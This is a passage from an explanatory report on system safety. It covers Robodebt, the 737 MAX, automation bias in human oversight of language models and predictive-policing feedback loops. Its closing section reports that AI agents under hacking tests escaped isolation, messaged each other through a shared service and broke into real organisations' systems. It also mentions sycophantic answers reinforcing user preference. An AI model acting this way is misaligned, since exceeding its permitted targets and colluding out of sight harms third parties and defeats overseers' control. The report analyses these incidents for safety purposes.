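Supporters of the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) have a better answer. The model does not require anyone's intentions to be good. A wrongful debt counts as a loss if stakeholders consider it unacceptable, even if a minister welcomed the revenue. Ministers are also part of the control structure, so an analyst can record their approval of the scheme as an unsafe control action and ask what they knew at the time. Supporters can therefore use "accident" as a technical term and still hold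 people politically responsible.

That answer depends on whom the analyst treats as a stakeholder. If a finance ministry draws up the list of losses for Robodebt, and the main entry is money paid to people who were not entitled to it, then DHS commits an unsafe control action whenever it fails to raise a debt, and averaging income looks like a safeguard. If recipients draw up the list and include having to pay money they do not owe, raising a debt from averaged income becomes the unsafe control action. Both analyses could follow the steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) correctly and produce opposite requirements.

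### Who decides what counts as a loss?

*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics cannot settle what it means for a system to be safe, and that the people the system affects have to take part in deciding. The term "hard choice" comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang and describes a choice between options that matter to a similar degree but differ so much in kind that they are not equal and neither is better. Weighing public money against the distress of people falsely accused could be an example. Developers who do not notice that they are making such a choice make it for everyone else when they pick an objective or a data source.

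Dobbe and colleagues examine several ways of getting feedback from the people affected, and consider each incomplete. Developers can try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, measure whether outcomes are equitable, or accept that people may refuse the system altogether. Robodebt illustrates the problem with relying on behaviour. Some people paid debts they did not owe when they could not prove otherwise, and a system that learned preferences from behaviour would have counted those payments as agreement with the bill.

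The paper adds dissent to the list, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who regards it as the feedback that shows when a democracy needs to change one of its rules. Developers should set up channels for dissent from the start and keep open the option of not building the system if disagreement persists. DHS did none of this, and it consulted no outside group representing recipients while it designed the scheme.

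But more consultation might not have helped. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, sent the responsible minister an accurate list of the scheme's faults, and the government continued the scheme. Giving people a way to object does not oblige anyone to act on their objections. Dobbe and colleagues address much of their advice to developers, but the people who could have stopped Robodebt were ministers and senior officials.

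Robodebt also required little judgment about what to count as a loss, because Parliament had already decided. Under the law, a person's benefit depended on actual fortnightly income, so a debt that ignored that income was a loss by the state's own standard. An analyst could have identified this loss by reading the statute or the 2014 advice, without a theory of stakeholders.

The Dutch case is harder because for years the courts said that the law required full repayment. An analyst who took the list of losses from the law would have counted a family's ruin as the system working correctly. Someone would have had to include the families' interests in the analysis, even though this went against the law as judges then understood it. STPA allows this but does not require it, and an analyst who works for the tax authority has little reason to do it.

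Public bodies may never list the outcomes they must prevent, which would leave the people at risk with no list to challenge. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed public professionals about the risks of machine learning and compared their answers with what systems theory would lead one to expect. The interviewees recognised many risks, but they did not mention explicit safety goals and constraints, a control structure to enforce them, or the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. They may not have mentioned everything their organisations do, and the researchers began from the hypothesis that systems theory suits the subject best.

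The Royal Commission's recommendations would make it harder to hide unwelcome feedback. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether the law must change. The tribunal should publish its important rulings, and departments should have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. Front-line staff should have a way to report problems, and managers should have to review those reports. The Royal Commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government, by then led by a different party, accepted the recommendations at least in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that those on the budget process and the Ombudsman are now in force.

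Holmes doubted that procedures would be enough to prevent another Robodebt. She wrote that prevention would depend on the will of the government of the day, and that politicians would have to stop setting taxpayers against people on benefits. In STAMP's terms, this is a problem at the top of the control structure, where voters are the main controllers. By her account, politicians had taught voters to see recipients as cheats.

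## What happens when human overseers misunderstand the system they oversee?

A human overseer can prevent an accident only by noticing that something is wrong. What people notice depends on their process model, or what they believe about the machine. The Tempe operator, for instance, had learned from many safe trips to expect that the car would cope. Process models go wrong in four main ways:

- **The model was false from the start.** The Therac-25's instructors taught an operator that an overdose was virtually impossible.
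- **Feedback is missing or late.** Leveson and Thomas describe pilots at the University of Graz who kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator. A real plane's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to.
- **Someone misreads the feedback.** Software can do this too. Wheel speed may briefly drop to zero while a plane's anti-skid system is working, and the automatic brakes may then stay off because their computer takes the plane to be stationary.
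- **The system changed after people learned it.** A car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars, the motion disabled them, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, its pilots did not know that Boeing had added software that earlier 737s lacked. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

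On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS, PBS reported. In their final report, quoted by Business Insider, they concluded that this omission "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems". The pilots also lacked feedback. An alert for disagreement between the plane's angle sensors did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet, according to Business Jet Traveler's summary of a congressional investigation.

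Boeing also had a false process model of the pilots. ASIS International reported that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to it in a simulator, and Boeing concealed that result. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessments. It also found that federal guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew.

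By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, so pilots' ignorance of the software cannot fully explain that crash. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail, as the procedure required, but then could not adjust the tail by hand. The crew had a better process model than the Lion Air pilots, but the command it led them to give did not work.

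The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy among Boeing's managers and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the plane's certification complied with the rules. The report took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two of the planes had crashed within five months.

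The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing improve alerts, procedures or training wherever pilots might not act as the manufacturer assumed. That recommendation makes the designer responsible for finding out what pilots will do.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

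Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Overseers also get worse at taking control, because skills fade without use, and they tend to have to take control when something unusual is happening and the process needs more skill than normal. If the computer also decides faster than people can follow, or weighs more information than they can, the overseer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge noted the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest spending on training.

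Researchers have since distinguished several problems grouped under "over-reliance". Complacency means checking the automation too rarely, typically because other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice too much weight, so that people miss problems it fails to flag or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

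Mode confusion means believing that a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Even an attentive and sceptical person can make this mistake. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) analyses the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which came in too low and slow at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot raised the nose while the engines were idling because he expected the automatic throttle to add power, but the throttle was in a "hold" mode that prevented this. Switching off both flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's steering, would have released the throttle from that mode. The pilot had called for this and assumed that his colleague had done it.

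These problems need different remedies. Giving the overseer fewer competing tasks can reduce complacency, but a pilot with nothing else to do could still misunderstand the throttle.

### Do people catch a language model's mistakes?

The classic experiment on automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which 80 students did a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that pointed out events needing a response. The aid missed a few events, and the students who had it responded to only 59% of those, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. Both groups had gauges that showed everything correctly, so the aid made people worse at using information in front of them.

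*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with planted errors on three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

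All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The training did not fully protect them from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap could reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but they can make overreliance worse. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. They relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when these came with an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

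In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to its accuracy.

STAMP provides a plausible reason for these results. An explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so it gives the overseer little new feedback about whether the answer is true, while a source leads to evidence that the model did not produce. However, the tasks were short and had factual answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well an employee would check hundreds of outputs a week for a year.

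### Laws that rely on a human overseer

Many governments make a human overseer the main safeguard against bad automated decisions. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some specify that officials may overrule the software, and others require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

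Green's first objection is that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Michigan's experience supports this, since many of its fraud findings were wrong even when a person had been involved. His second objection is that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed software. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and that official then takes the blame when something goes wrong.

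Before the agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should need democratic approval to proceed.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or deciding on benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

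Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The experiments give reason to doubt that awareness will help much. The doctors in Pakistan had been taught to question a model's output and still did worse when its advice was wrong. Another, more promising article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum number of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could meet the wording with a well-trained employee who approves almost everything.

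Green's criticism applies less fully to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also requires risk management, accuracy and good data. A human overseer is a more reasonable safeguard when the system has passed other checks.

### When human oversight works

People do sometimes catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate with the help of software that scored each child's risk. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores, and nobody told the workers. They were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

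These workers had heard the caller's account and could consult the family's records, so they could notice a wrong score. A reviewer who sees only a score, or only a model's summary of a document, has no other information to check it against.

Overseers also need time and authority. A Lion Air pilot facing an unexplained fault had seconds, whereas a call worker could look something up. Authority includes being able to say no without being penalized, so an employee whose boss counts overruled recommendations as mistakes does not really have it. Changing the order of work can also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people followed wrong advice less often when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw its suggestion. People also liked these designs least, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to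 avoid them.

Experience only partly protects overseers from following a system's bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

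Adding a person can lower performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, which is a reason to worry about overseers who are less capable than the system they check.

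An overseer who reduces accuracy on average may still be worth keeping to prevent a rare disaster, hear an appeal or answer for a decision, and most of these experiments did not measure any of that. But if the overseer lacks time, authority, independent information and practice, people may gradually stop exercising real oversight while the procedure stays in place. Barrett and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control.

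### Turning "operator error" into design requirements

Engineers using standard STPA consider why a person might give an unsafe command, but the method offers limited guidance on how people think. France's 2017 MIT master's thesis, *Engineering for humans*, adds guidance to help engineers work out why an unsafe action might look appropriate to the person taking it. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied this extension to how the pilots of Air France flight 447 controlled the plane's pitch during the stall.

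The extension divides a person's process model into beliefs about the machine's current state, its behaviour and the surroundings. After identifying an unsafe control action, the analyst asks which false belief could lead to it, how the person could have come to hold that belief, and why someone whose beliefs were all correct might still choose the unsafe action.

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to a car that parks itself, in a project between General Motors and MIT. One unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the car fails to react to an obstacle. An accident report might call this inattention. The explanations below come from the paper's analysis, and the requirements illustrate what an engineer could derive from each.

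| Why the driver does not brake | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The parking system switched itself off and the driver did not notice | The car must give a clear signal whenever the system switches off |
| The driver noticed the change but did not understand it | The signal must tell the driver to take over braking |
| The driver does not know that the brake pedal works during automated parking | The car must explain this before parking starts |
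| The driver is still waiting for the car to react | The car must show whether it has detected the obstacle while there is still time to brake |

Telling drivers to pay attention would not fix the third problem at all, and might not fix the others.

The researchers compared four versions of the parking system. The simplest only steered, and the most automated also braked, accelerated, changed gear and watched for obstacles. They found 42, 41, 38 and 44 unsafe control actions by the driver, in order of increasing automation, while those by the computer rose from 5 to 28. The most automated version therefore had more ways for the computer to go wrong and no fewer for the driver, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. The counts do not show which version is safest, because they leave out how often each error would happen and how much harm it would do.

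Thomas gives the example of cars already on the road with a gear lever that returned to the same position after every use. Drivers got out believing they had put the car in park. US regulators found the lever unintuitive and its feedback poor. Audi used a similar lever in its A8, but the car's software applied the parking brake if the driver got out, which made the same mistake much less dangerous.

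Harrington's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) extends France's work to managers and regulators, who can also have false process models. Her templates help engineers without training in human factors find explanations. Her example is an official at the US Food and Drug Administration who does not audit the maker of a faulty medical device. The official may have no authority to order the audit, may assume that a colleague has already ordered it, or may skip a check because it rarely finds anything. The reports the official relies on may also measure something other than the device's safety, just as the healthcare algorithm used costs as a measure of illness.

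These methods produce possible explanations, but engineers still have to watch real users to find out which ones occur. The company must also be willing to act on what they find. Boeing had findings of this kind from its own simulator and kept them from the FAA.

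## How do deployed algorithms create runaway feedback loops?

Human overseers can misunderstand a machine because they get poor feedback. An algorithm that learns from new data can have a worse problem, because its decisions may determine what data it gets. If a bank rejects a loan applicant, its software doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid. Police software that learns from recorded crime gets more records from streets where officers spend more time.

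In a runaway feedback loop, a system's outputs shape its later inputs so that an initial difference or error grows. In STAMP's terms, the controller's commands determine what its sensors record. A false process model can therefore lead to commands that produce feedback supporting it, and the error never shows in the data. Much of the research on these loops concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

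### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) set out to compare police records with an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about drug use. They applied the survey to a simulated population matching the residents of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

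According to these estimates, drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But in 2010 the police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely poor, non-white areas as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor. The algorithm assigns each small area a steady background rate of crime and adds a temporary increase after each recorded crime, much as seismologists model aftershocks. The areas with the highest predicted crime get extra patrols the next day. In a simulation of 2011, the algorithm targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

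This result shows the software reproducing old bias, but it does not involve a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased the recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the new records back into it. The algorithm increasingly predicted that most crime would happen in the places it was already targeting. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase rather than measuring what officers do.

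According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it leaves drug crime out of its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any of the predictions PredPol had made for its customers. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drug crime because they could check it against the survey. They argue that any police record depends on where officers look and who calls them.

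PredPol's choice of crimes still matters because victims often report burglaries and car thefts themselves, so those records depend less on where police patrol.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with one officer and two areas. An urn of coloured balls represents the crime records, with one colour for each area. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model assumes that the officer discovers incidents at the true rate in both areas, so any distortion comes from the loop and not from prejudiced policing.

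Let *p* be the share of balls that belong to area A, which is also the chance that the officer goes there. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that a visit to A or B finds an incident. If the urn contains *N* balls, three things can happen:

- With probability *pa*, the officer finds an incident in A, and *p* rises by (1 − *p*)/(*N* + 1).
- With probability (1 − *p*)*b*, the officer finds an incident in B, and *p* falls by *p*/(*N* + 1).
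- Otherwise the officer finds nothing, and *p* stays the same.

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives the drift:

Expected change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)/(*N* + 1)

If A has more crime than B, the drift is positive whenever both areas get some patrols, even when A's share of patrols already matches its share of crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime, even if the two crime rates are as close as 11% and 10%.

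In a hypothetical example of a runaway feedback loop, a police department divides 1,000 patrols a month between areas A and B in proportion to the incidents recorded in each the previous month. A patrol finds an incident 11% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, so dividing patrols in proportion to these rates would give A 11/21 of them, or 52.4%.

| Month | Patrols sent to A | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B | A's share of the month's records |
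|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 55 | 50 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 58 | 48 | 54.8% |
| 11 | 72.2% | 79 | 28 | 74.0% |
| 25 | 90.8% | 100 | 9 | 91.6% |
| 51 | 99.2% | 109 | 1 | 99.2% |

The first month's records are accurate because both areas got the same number of patrols. The department then moves patrols towards A, so the second month's records reflect both A's higher crime rate and its extra patrols. The total number of incidents found rises from 105 a month to 110. A police chief who judged the software by that number would conclude it was improving.

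The loop runs quickly here because the department uses only one month of records. Ensign and colleagues' basic urn model keeps every record, so its drift slows as records accumulate. With the same crime rates and an even start, B's records would have to multiply about 3.5 billion times before A got 90% of the patrols. The proof therefore describes the very long run, and the speed of a real loop depends partly on how soon the software discards old records.

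If the two areas have equal crime rates, *a* − *b* is zero, so the patrols don't drift towards either area or towards an even split. In the urn, they settle at a random split that depends on the starting balls. Every split is equally likely if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, but with a long history, the split stays close to where it began. Oakland's two areas with the most records had 609 and 379 past incidents. If their true crime rates were equal, the loop would preserve the old bias without enlarging it, and the first area would keep getting about 62% of the patrols.

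A rule that sends police only to the top-ranked places can be more prone to runaway feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Chapman and colleagues in which crimes occurred at random across a map. Police went to the ten areas that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest, and clear hot spots formed within 48 simulated days. None formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

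### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy in which the software discards some of what the patrols find. It keeps each finding with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to area A, it keeps 10% of the findings from A and 90% of those from area B.

The expected number of records kept per patrol is then *pa*(1 − *p*) for A and (1 − *p*)*bp* for B. Both contain *p*(1 − *p*), so their ratio is *a* to *b* however the department divides its patrols. In the made-up department, 900 patrols in A would find 99 incidents, and the software would keep about 9.9 of them. The 100 patrols in B would find 10, and it would keep 9. The ratio of kept records is 11 to 10, which matches the true crime rates.

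The correction also reverses the drift when A gets too many patrols. The expected change in *p* becomes proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)[*a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*], which is positive when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*), negative when it is above, and zero when the two are equal.

The researchers tested the correction using estimated rates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland with the most records. A proportional policy would send 56.7% of patrols to the first area. The ordinary urn model eventually sent 100% there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%. They also simulated a year of PredPol's algorithm 300 times, using the previous 180 days of records. The correction kept allocations around the right ratio, though they were still noisy, whereas the uncorrected allocations varied widely from run to run.

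In the example above, the software wastes data by discarding about 90 of the 109 incidents. The researchers note that it could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Neither version can recover once an area gets no patrols, because no new findings arrive from there.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because police can record them without a patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both follow the true rates, the urn's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, a small error compared with 100%. But in the simulations of PredPol's algorithm, the loop remained a problem even with many reported crimes.

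All these results assume that the records would be accurate if patrols were equal. If officers look harder for drugs in one area, or residents of another distrust the police and rarely call them, the correction will reproduce those differences. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail in such cases.

### What happened in real cities?

In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, human analysts chose the places to patrol on some days and PredPol's algorithm chose them on others. Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference between the two in the proportions of arrests by racial or ethnic group. The places the algorithm chose had more arrests, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there.

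This is evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested. It is weaker evidence against a feedback loop because the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after using the software for a long time, as Semsar and colleagues point out. The human analysts may also have relied on records that earlier patrols had shaped. The Markup identifies the researchers as PredPol's founders, so they had an interest in the result.

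Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) studied how police patrols affected the places that PredPol selected for them in a large US jurisdiction. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software predicted, which changed the places on their patrol maps. In the background, PredPol kept calculating which places it would have selected under the old settings. Jabri could therefore compare these places with similar ones that officers had been told to patrol.

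The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 selected places. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. The effect on arrests differed by race. Arrests for serious violent crime fell for White people, and there were signs that traffic arrests rose for Black people.

These findings suggest that patrols could either weaken the loop or reinforce it. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries are recorded and the software becomes less likely to send officers back. It becomes more likely to do so if patrols uncover offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded. The urn model includes discovery but not deterrence. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, the software did not use traffic incidents to choose patrol areas, so the extra traffic records could not directly reinforce its choices. Her study shows that patrols change crime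 records, but it does not trace a complete runaway loop.

Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore suggests that traditional hot spots policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers where crime has been high, may be no safer than predictive policing. It also produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it could become worse over a longer period. Some versions increasingly sent officers to White neighbourhoods. A loop amplifies whatever pattern the records and the allocation rule favour, which may differ from the pattern in Oakland.

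### When does retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalises the problem to any prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. As the data change, the bank repeatedly retrains and redeploys its model. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it helps produce gives the same model.

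Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, curves upwards around the best model. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Retraining settles if people's responses to the model are weak enough compared with how clearly the data determine the best model.

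Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a yes-or-no outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining alternates between the two predictions forever. Something similar would happen if a traffic app's warning made every driver avoid a road, and the next day's all-clear brought them all back.

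A stable model can still do harm, as a loan example adapted from the paper's mathematics shows. Suppose a borrower has a 70% chance of default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank charges more as the predicted risk rises above 50%, and each percentage point above that level adds a fifth of a point to the true risk. A model trained on past loans predicts 70%, but the higher interest raises the true risk to 74%. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, which raises the true risk to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75% and matches the true risk, but the bank's higher interest has added five points to that risk.

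Choosing the model with the lowest error would not protect the borrower either. In this example, that model predicts about an 83% chance of default, because charging still more interest makes default more likely and therefore easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can be far from those with the lowest error, and develops methods for finding the lowest-error models. Other researchers have focused on making retraining settle on a stable model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists methods that limit how much the model changes between rounds or use results from several earlier rounds, as well as one designed to protect underrepresented groups.

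The police department's loop also stabilizes. Once every patrol goes to A, every new record comes from A, so retraining changes nothing. An analyst therefore has to ask both whether a system settles and which losses it produces afterward.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) classify loops by what an algorithm's decision changes. They checked the scheme against 24 papers on automated decisions.

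| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | What people are actually like | News recommendations change a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system observes about people | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Machine learning model | Which cases enter the training data | Police software receives records only from patrolled areas |
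| Outcome | The result the system tries to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower default |

The classification helps because different loops need different remedies. Ensign and colleagues' correction suits the machine learning model loop, where crimes happen in both areas but some never enter the records. It would not help a borrower who defaults because of the interest rate, since the bank has recorded that default correctly.

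People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. A student might study to meet a college's admission standard and become better qualified. Another might only practise for the entrance test, which changes the score but not the ability it is supposed to measure.

Pagan and colleagues simulated the loops on an online platform that decides whether to recommend a particular item. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. A group less interested in the item shrank from 504 of the platform's 1,000 users to 89. In the individual version, recommendations pushed users' interests towards opposite extremes.

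In the feature version, however, the system began with a bias, underestimating one group's interest, and new click data gradually corrected it. Feedback can therefore repair a false process model when it brings in accurate information. These results come from simulations whose designers decided in advance how users would respond, so they do not show that recommendations polarise people on real platforms.

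Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from what people searched for, overestimated the number of cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related searches to people who were not ill. If that explanation is right, the suggestions distorted the system's data, but this was not necessarily a complete feedback loop, because the flu estimates may not have influenced the suggestions.

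### Can people and AI models amplify each other's errors?

Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in the laboratory. They showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. The answers were slightly biased, and an image-recognition network trained on them became more biased than the people had been. A new group of people then gave their own answers, saw the network's and could change theirs. This group became more biased as they worked with the network. Bias did not grow in a similar experiment in which people interacted only with other people.

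In this experiment, bias passed from people to a machine and on to other people. To find out whether the bias would keep growing or level off, researchers would have to retrain the network on the second group's answers. The network was a simple image classifier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a chatbot.

Other studies test individual steps in the loop. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people who had classified images with a biased AI's help kept making its characteristic mistakes after the help ended. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o and other language models appeared more biased than people when judging competence from faces. The researchers caution that this result needs testing with other prompts and in more realistic conditions.

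Flattery may create a feedback loop through users' preferences. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. They found that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and that these answers also increased people's trust in the model and their preference for it. If a company trained its next model on users' ratings, that preference could produce still more flattery. The summary doesn't cover the effects of such retraining.

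Retraining can also create a feedback loop without changing anyone's opinions, for example if AI-written code becomes the baseline for checking later AI-written code. To break such a loop, a company needs some evidence that did not come from its models, much as a police department needs crime records that do not depend on where the software sent its patrols.

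## Do the 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test fit the same pattern?

AI companies test what their models can do before releasing them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing for hacking ability had broken into other organisations' real systems. The companies had meant the agents to attack only practice targets.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, explains how the company ran the test and responded. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what the agents did and why. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic analysed its incidents with STAMP, so the STAMP reading below is this report's own.

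### What OpenAI's staff knew

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. Safety therefore depended on isolating each agent from the others and from the internet, but the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software.

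| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What staff learned | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages on the shared service and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this | OpenAI's report describes no response |
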